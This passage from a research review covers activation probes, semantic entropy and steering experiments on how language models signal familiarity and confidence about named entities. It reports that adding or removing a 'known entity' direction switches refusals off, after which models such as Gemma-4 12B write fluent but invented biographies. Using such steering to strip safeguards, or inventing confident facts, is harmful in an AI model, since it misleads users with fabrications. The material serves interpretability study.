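| 1.5B | 0.95 | 6 / 36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 16 / 26 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 24 / 18 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 33 / 9 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The scores of 0.68 to 0.83 may not mean much, because they again come from the best layer and the groups are now very small. With 9 wrong and 33 right answers, the AUROC of a useless measure in a single layer has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The best layer for concentration in the 11B model was also one of the first layers, which Brzezinka takes as a sign of noise. The entropy of the first answer token did about as well, at 0.70.

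Brzezinka also tried counting an athlete as right if at least four, or at least three, of the five answers passed. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the better concentration measure scored between 0.68 and 0.78 and the probe between 0.58 and 0.93. Each scored higher in some of the comparisons.

The probe has not clearly detected correctness, despite its high score in the 11B model. In the 7B model it scored 0.71, but a probe scored 0.82 when Brzezinka shuffled the labels once. Concentration may still be weakly related to correctness, since 42 athletes are too few to rule this out, but any such relationship is much weaker than the one with familiarity.

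The difference between familiarity and correctness also shows up across model sizes. Under the lenient grading, the number of famous athletes for whom all five answers were right rose from 6 in the smallest model to 33 in the largest, while the AUROC for famous versus invented names stayed between 0.95 and 0.98. Even in the smallest model, the signal distinguished famous names from invented ones, but the model's descriptions of famous athletes usually included something made up.

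### Comparing answers by meaning

Brzezinka also tested semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty based on what a model writes rather than on its activations. The model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers. For five answers, it is 0 if all have the same meaning, 0.95 if three agree and the other two each mean something different, and 1.61 if all five have different meanings.

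Semantic entropy reflects output confidence more closely than familiarity does, because a model that spreads its probability over different answers tends to contradict itself. For famous athletes, average semantic entropy fell from 0.91 in the smallest model to 0.26 in the largest, so the larger models were more consistent.

The smallest model's results give some evidence that concentration tracks familiarity rather than confidence. The model's answers about famous athletes varied considerably, yet concentration distinguished those athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for semantic entropy. If concentration measured only how settled the model was on an answer, it should not have separated the names so much better than semantic entropy did. However, five answers give only a rough estimate of semantic entropy, which could explain part of the gap.

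The entropy of the first answer token was also worse at separating famous from invented names, at 0.68 to 0.83. But the first token of "Robert Lewandowski is a footballer" only repeats the name from the question, so its entropy may reveal little about how sure the model is of the facts. A better test would compare two groups of equally famous athletes, one on whom the model's answers are consistent and one on whom they are not.

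Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy detects wrong answers better than concentration does. Semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 for correctness in the three larger models. But these figures cover all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, whereas the concentration results cover only the famous ones.

As in the earlier example with a hundred questions, familiarity can produce a high score on such a mixture. Under the strictest grading, the 11B model was right about 19 famous athletes and wrong about 23. If the 84 obscure and invented athletes all count as wrong, a signal that only separated famous athletes from the rest would rank 84 of the 107 wrong cases below any right one and tie with the other 23. Its AUROC would be

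(84 + 0.5 × 23) / 107 = 0.89,

which is higher than semantic entropy's 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.84 for the 4.5B model and 0.86 for the 7B model, again above semantic entropy. These scores therefore do not show that semantic entropy can detect mistakes about famous athletes.

Cheang and colleagues tested a similar consistency score separately on each kind of error, using five answers per question. In LLaMA-3-8B, the score detected unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.84 but associated errors with only 0.62. A model that has learned a strong but misleading association tends to repeat the same mistake, so checking whether its answers agree does little to reveal the error.

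### Predicting accuracy before the answer

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model will answer correctly, using only its activations from before it writes the answer. Their results suggest that the activations contain more useful information than the findings on familiar errors imply.

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, predicted how well a model would answer questions about a person or thing from the name alone. They placed the name in a neutral sentence and took the hidden state at its last token from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network. After rescaling and averaging the three vectors, they calculated

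predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ.

Here z₁ to zₙ are the entries of the averaged vector, and the probe learns the weights θ₁ to θₙ from names for which the model's accuracy is known. The formula keeps the prediction between 0 and 1.

The researchers used 3,472 names, with an average of about five questions each, and tested the probes on names absent from the probes' training data. In six models, the probes' predictions correlated with the share of questions answered correctly, at 0.58 to 0.68. When two models wrote biographies, predictions from probes trained on these questions also correlated with the share of accurate claims, at about 0.6.

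In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used the whole question instead of the name. They trained probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. The probes also predicted accuracy on other sets of knowledge questions. The probes did better than methods that did not use the activations and than asking the models how confident they were.

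The probes also worked on new collections, so they probably learned more than the quirks of one set of trivia questions. They could still be detecting familiarity, though, because familiarity signals also transfer. Brzezinka trained probes to separate famous from invented names in one category and tested them in another, and their average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 in each model.

Those probes were sensitive to the wording of the question. In the 7B model, a probe trained on cities had an AUROC of only 0.64 on athletes, partly because the prompts asked "what" for cities and "who" for people. When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly in all four models. Probes trained on cities did less well on writers, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.98.

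Errors about familiar names are harder for accuracy probes to detect. Cheang and colleagues tested a name probe that follows Gottesman and Geva's approach, and its AUROC fell from 0.91 for unassociated errors to 0.65 for associated ones. The probe may therefore predict accuracy largely by separating familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

Some evidence also suggests that activations contain information about the right answer even when the model chooses a wrong one. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained probes to find the correct option, and they were right more often than the models themselves. Familiarity with the question cannot explain this, because it does not indicate which option is correct. But the probes were trained on labelled answers to each set of questions, so they may have picked up patterns in the test that the models were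 not using.

### Do the probes beat popularity?

If a probe detected only how well known a subject was, researchers could use public statistics instead. Gottesman and Geva tested this with Wikipedia page views. Raw view counts correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, less than half as strongly as the probes did.

Raw views are a weak comparison, however, because a few pages have far more views than the rest. Suppose four people's pages have 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 views, and a model's accuracy on those people is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between accuracy and raw views is 0.82, although ranking the people by views also ranks them by accuracy. Using the logarithm of the views raises the correlation to 1.

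Gottesman and Geva also tried a logarithmic version of the popularity measure. The probes still did better in every model and task, but only slightly for biographies written by Vicuna 13B, where the correlation was 0.66 for the probe and 0.65 for popularity.

In Cheang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3-8B, the name probe detected unassociated errors only slightly better than popularity did (0.91 compared with 0.87). The difference was larger for associated errors (0.65 compared with 0.48), so the probe contained some information that page views did not. Part of that information could be the type of question, since the sentences mentioned the father, mother, spouse or date of birth before the name.

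A probe could also predict accuracy better than popularity does by measuring familiarity more precisely. Page views measure what people look up, not what the model read during training. Suppose the model's exposure to a subject correlates with its accuracy on that subject at 0.65, and page views correlate with exposure at 0.6 but have no other link to accuracy. Page views would then correlate with accuracy at 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39, while a probe that measured exposure perfectly, and nothing else, would reach 0.65.

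Another result from Gottesman and Geva fits this explanation. When they trained LLaMA2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, the probe's scores for those subjects rose, while scores for other subjects tended to fall. The probe therefore responded to the model's own training, which page views cannot measure. But the articles made the subjects more familiar and also taught the model facts about them, so either change could explain the higher scores.

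Gottesman and Geva's probe cannot separate right from wrong answers about the same subject, because it gives each name a single score. Pythia 12B answered about two-thirds of 12 questions on George Washington correctly, and the probe would give all 12 the same score. A probe that uses the whole question could do better.

Researchers could test such a probe on people for whom a model names one parent correctly and the other wrongly, with equal numbers of mistakes about fathers and mothers. If the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones, it could not be relying on the person's popularity or the type of question, so it would have to be using information about the particular fact. Researchers would also have to check how often each parent appears in the training data, because the data may contain more about one than the other.

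## Changing activations to see what they control

A signal can closely track a model's certainty without affecting the model's output. To test whether a signal has an effect, researchers change the activation while the model is running and see whether the output changes. For example, capping an entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small made the model more certain of repeated text, so the neuron's activity must normally reduce certainty. Similar experiments can show whether a familiarity signal changes how often a model answers questions, and whether a confidence signal changes how much confidence the model expresses.

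### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, experimented on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of simpler vectors:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ,

where h is the hidden state, b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction and each a is the activity of that feature on the current input. Training penalises every active feature, so most of the a's are zero. For example, the state (3, 3) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), which uses two features, or about 4.2 × (0.71, 0.71), which uses one. The penalty favours the second version. A feature in this sense is a direction that can involve every entry of the hidden state, unlike the single-unit features of an image classifier.

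The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models from Google for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other. A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four categories and chose those that ranked highest.

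The best features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one was active on well-known names in every category, and another was active on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an altered film title. The unknown-name features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The label "known" depends on whether the model answers correctly, so it mixes familiarity with correctness. A famous person would count as unknown if the model got every fact about them wrong. However, Ferrando and colleagues measure the features at the last token of the name, which comes before "born" in "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" The features can therefore reflect what the model has stored about the name, but they can hardly reflect its confidence in an answer, because it has not yet processed the whole question.

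### Steering refusals

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the hidden state:

new h = h + α × d,

where α sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. The unmodified model refused some of them. With the unknown-name feature increased, it refused almost all of them in every category. With the known-name feature increased, refusals fell slightly. In one example, the model had declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown but invented an answer after steering. Increasing the unknown-name feature had the opposite effect on a question about a famous player, which the model then refused to answer.

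The researchers also removed the unknown-name direction by changing the weights so that no part of the model could add anything along it. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), a component that would have added (3, 4) to the hidden state now adds (0, 4). Refusals fell sharply. Removal is better evidence than steering that the model normally uses the direction, because it takes away the model's own signal instead of adding an artificial one.

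The autoencoder learned these features from the base model, which Google had not yet trained to hold conversations and decline some questions. Since the features also affected refusals in the chat model, chat training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to. If the two were at right angles, the combined state would be about 2.2 times as long as the original. Because transformers rescale the hidden state before using it, the original contents would then shrink to about 45% of their usual size. Strong steering can therefore change behaviour partly by weakening the other information in the state, so researchers need to compare its effects with those of equally long vectors in random directions.

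### Why a steered model invents answers

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to see how the features act. They ran the model on one prompt with a known name and another with an unknown name, copied activations from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second run's prediction moved towards the first's. They found attention heads in the later layers that carry facts from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer.

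These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and increasing the known-name feature raised it. This may explain why steering can make the model invent facts. The model draws more heavily on the name, as it would for a famous person, but the name's hidden state contains few facts to retrieve.

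The features also affected what the model claimed to know. When asked whether it was sure it knew a player or film, the model favoured "yes" even for unknown names. The known-name feature increased this preference slightly, and the unknown-name feature reduced it for names the model did know. The model was reporting confidence that it recognised a name, not that it could get a fact right.

A separate search looked for features that distinguish right from wrong answers, using only questions the chat model had not refused. The best feature in an earlier Gemma model was active at the end of the prompt and had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was most active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation, which fits uncertainty better than familiarity. But the questions covered both well-known and obscure names, so the AUROC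 could partly reflect the feature distinguishing between those.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku by another method. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes replacing parts of a language model with a more interpretable component trained to imitate those parts, then graphing how the component's features influence one another and the output. A companion paper applied the method to Claude and, according to the summary in *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, found that refusal is the default and that "known entity" features suppress it.

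Suppose the refusal features have an activity of 5 unless something inhibits them, and a recognised name lowers this by 8, though activity cannot go below 0. The table shows what would happen with three questions.

| Question | Inhibition from the name | Refusal activity | Probability of the best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of an unknown player | 0 | 5 | 0.1 | Refusal |
| Birthplace of a famous player | 8 | 0 | 0.9 | Right answer |
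| First school of the famous player | 8 | 0 | 0.1 | Invented answer |

In the last case, the model recognises the player but has never learned where he went to school. His name still switches off the refusal, so the model answers with a plausible school, although it gives no school a high probability.

In this kind of mistake, the name is familiar but the model's confidence in its answer is low. Output confidence is equally low for the unknown player's birthplace and the famous player's school, but the model declines only the first question. If low confidence were enough to keep the refusal active, it would decline both. These mistakes also differ from the association-driven errors in Cheang and colleagues' study, in which the model was usually confident of the wrong answer.

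A real model could combine both signals, for example by letting low confidence restore the refusal later. The graphs might not show this, because the method does not trace how attention patterns form.

Recognition features can also operate when the model has learned a fact wrongly. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that, in Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering still had its usual effect. The model evidently recognises the tower, but recognising an entity does not ensure that what the model has learned about it is correct.

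### Familiarity and popularity in 1,440 names

If the signal is familiarity, it should rise gradually from obscure names to famous ones. Grzegorz Brzezinka's first study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared only famous, obscure and invented names. For the second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka collected 1,440 Polish names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 60 invented names and 300 real ones, with 30 from each tenth of the range of Polish Wikipedia page views. The invented names had about as many tokens as the real ones, so length could not be used to tell them apart.

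He tested twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM are Polish models, while Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models with no special focus on Polish. For each model, he trained a probe to separate the most popular real names from invented ones, using the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. He used the probe's estimate that a name was real as the name's familiarity score. He then measured how well the score ranked the real names by page views, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

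| Model | Correlation of familiarity score with page views |
|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.35 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 |
| PLLuM 8B | 0.36 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 12B | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 |

Size explains little of the difference between families, since Qwen3 hardly improved between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Polish training matters more. PLLuM's 8B model is Llama 3.1 8B trained further on Polish text, and its 12B model is Mistral NeMo trained the same way. With architecture and size unchanged, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 for the 8B model and from 0.10 to 0.28 for the 12B model. However, the new text added facts as well as familiarity, as in Gottesman and Geva's further training of LLaMA2.

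Gemma-4 and Qwen3 may still have a familiarity signal despite their low correlations. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. Some of this separation may come from spelling, because a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79. The correlations may be low partly because Polish page views are a poor guide to a multilingual model's exposure.

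In an earlier experiment with the names from the first study, Brzezinka trained probes on questions in Polish or English and tested them on questions in the other language. The probes kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC, so the language of the question made little difference. On names that were new to the probes, they kept 98 to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74 to 93% in the Gemma-4 models.

Bielik 11B's accuracy rose with a name's popularity, from 6% for the least-viewed names to 68% for the most-viewed. The familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and category. Like Gottesman and Geva's probe, the score may simply measure exposure better than page views do.

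Refusal patterns differed across model families. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models each gave 1,600 answers, none of them refusals. Gemma-4 12B refused 52 to 64% of the time when asked about people, depending on their profession, but 3% of the time when asked about cities. In Gemma-4, some other rule about people seems to add to the effect of familiarity.

Gemma-4 was also often wrong when it did not refuse to answer. Of the 149 real people and places it generally gave answers about, it was right most of the time about only 13. The model apparently recognised many names well enough to respond without having learned the facts.

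### One direction that controls refusal

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4 12B, the only one of these models that refused. He used the athletes from his first study rather than the 1,440 new names. He subtracted the average activation vector for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, at layer 30, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a familiarity direction, d. While the model wrote, he changed its hidden state at every token to

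h + α × (‖h‖ / √3,840) × d,

where ‖h‖ is the norm of the hidden state and 3,840 is its number of entries. A positive α pushes the state towards the famous athletes, and a negative one away from them.

| Athletes | Refusals without steering | Strength (α) | Refusals with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | −24 | 100% |
| Obscure and invented | 73% | 8 or more | 0% |

Refusals changed steadily with steering strength across 13 settings. When the model stopped refusing questions about unfamiliar athletes, it invented fluent biographies. The share of coherent, non-refusing answers about these athletes rose from 27% to 100%.

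The steering was much gentler than in Gemma 2. The hidden state has a length of about √3,840, or 62, so a strength of 8 adds a vector 13% as long, and a strength of −24 adds one 39% as long. If the added vector is at right angles to the hidden state, the norm grows by less than 1% at strength 8 and by about 7% at strength −24. Refusals can therefore disappear with almost no change in activation magnitude at that layer, and the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

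Steering with random vectors of the same length confirms this. These vectors never produced a refusal in Polish, and at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, they made every output repetitive, garbled or otherwise broken. None of the outputs steered with the familiarity direction failed the checks for this kind of damage, although the checks detect only severe damage, not changes in meaning.

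The experiment covered only one model and one category of names. Brzezinka also calculated the direction from the same athletes he tested it on, which may have exaggerated its effect. When he calculated the direction from some of the athletes and applied it to the others, it separated famous from unfamiliar ones almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.80. This is partly reassuring, but he did not steer the model on new names in that check.

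### Moving confidence from one answer to another

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal about an answer, rather than about a name as in the refusal experiments. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They focused on the line-break token directly after the answer, where the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating.

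In the main experiment, the researchers copied the hidden state at the line break from one question (the donor) into the same position in another (the recipient), leaving the recipient's text unchanged. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the rating of the recipient's answer, and copying in the other direction raised it. The effect was largest at layer 26.

Any activation taken from another question may disturb a model, so the researchers also swapped activations between questions with similar ratings. These swaps produced smaller changes, and swaps at the token after the line break had no comparable effect. The hidden state at the line break therefore contains something that the model uses to rate its answer and that still works when moved to a different question and answer.

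Kumaran and colleagues found similar evidence with other interventions. Replacing the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages reduced reported confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. Replacing the line break's state with an average partly disrupted the ratings, which suggests that the model normally relies on it. Probes could also read confidence from the next token's state, even though changing that state did not affect the ratings, so a signal can be readable where the model does not use it.

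In the same study, the researchers made a confidence direction from 25 high-rated and 25 low-rated answers, all of them correct, and steered with it at layer 25. At the line break, steering towards high confidence reduced the hidden state's norm by 4% at one strength and 9% at a greater one, while steering towards low confidence increased it by 4% and 10%. At the next token, a direction made in the same way had the opposite effect. A larger norm can therefore go with lower confidence at one token and higher confidence at the next, so the norm has no fixed meaning even within one layer.

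These changes in length were within the normal range between questions, but some of the changes in direction were not. The researchers describe all their interventions as staying within natural variation, but at the greater strength, the steered states differed more in direction from the originals than 95% of pairs of ordinary states differ from each other. This objection applies less to the weaker steering and the swaps.

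### More than token probability, but perhaps not more than familiarity

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether reported confidence simply reflects how probable the answer's tokens were. Six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first token's, together explained 10% of the variation in reported confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, from which the model predicts the answer's first word, did not change the rating.

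The signal at the line break therefore carries information beyond these summaries of token probability. The comparison is limited because the summaries cover only the tokens the model wrote, not how probable the alternatives were, and the analysis accounted only for linear relationships. The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where the swaps had the most effect, so some of the additional information may not contribute to that effect.

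Additional information doesn't necessarily make confidence more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the model's own confidence ratings.

The researchers matched donors and recipients by the length of the question and answer, but not by how well known the subjects were, so the swap did not control for familiarity. Most high-confidence donors could concern famous people, and most low-confidence donors obscure ones. In that case, the swaps would give the same result if the line break stored only "familiar" or "unfamiliar" and the model based its rating on that.

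The swap also worked on maths problems, where recognising a famous name is an unlikely explanation. But a model's training data may still have contained more of some types of problem than others. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, high-confidence donors produced most of the effect, perhaps because about 92% of its ratings were already "Almost certain".

A stricter experiment would use two questions about the same famous person, such as one about a birthplace the model is sure of and one about a school it is not. If swapping the activations at the line break between the two questions still changed the ratings, familiarity with the person could not be the reason. An even stricter experiment would use the same question with two different answers, provided the two answers were similarly common words or names.

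### What steering cannot prove

Steering shows that changing a signal affects a model's behaviour, but not that the signal normally determines that behaviour. In Brzezinka's results, for example, the concentration of activity at a middle layer predicted which famous athletes Gemma-4 refused to discuss, with an AUROC of 0.96. For obscure and invented athletes, the middle-layer familiarity signal predicted refusals little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Yet steering along the familiarity direction removed every refusal in those groups too.

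Suppose the model refuses when caution is greater than familiarity. All unfamiliar athletes have a familiarity of 1, but caution is 0 for some and 3 for others. Within this group, only the differences in caution explain why the model refuses some names and not others. Adding 8 to familiarity would still stop all the refusals. The experiment would show that familiarity can control refusal, but not why the model refused one unfamiliar name and answered about another.

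Some evidence supports such an additional influence. In later layers, probes predicted refusals about unfamiliar athletes with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Brzezinka made a second direction from the difference in layer 44 activations between refused and answered questions. Steering away from refusal along this direction reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, but steering towards refusal increased them only a little. Neither had any effect for famous athletes.

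He also steered at every token of the answer, not only where he had measured familiarity, so the direction may have changed how the model wrote the answer as well as its initial choice between answering and refusing. Steering only at the end of the question, by an amount that occurs naturally and for new names, would be a closer test of what the model does by itself.

A direction can also combine several properties. Famous athletes differ from obscure and invented ones in how often the model read about them, how much it learned about them and how probable its answers are. Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's puts all these differences into the same vector. If steering along that vector changes whether the model refuses, any of these differences could be responsible. The confidence direction in Gemma 3 comes only from correct answers, so it cannot simply separate right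 answers from wrong ones, but it may still include familiarity.

None of these experiments shows that a model uses such a direction to judge whether its answer is right. Researchers could test this by measuring the signal, before changing any activations, for right and wrong answers about equally famous people. If the signal were lower for the wrong answers, and removing that difference made the model equally sure of both, the model would be using the signal to detect its own errors. If the signal were the same for both, steering could make the model refuse all of these questions or none of them, but not only the ones it gets wrong.
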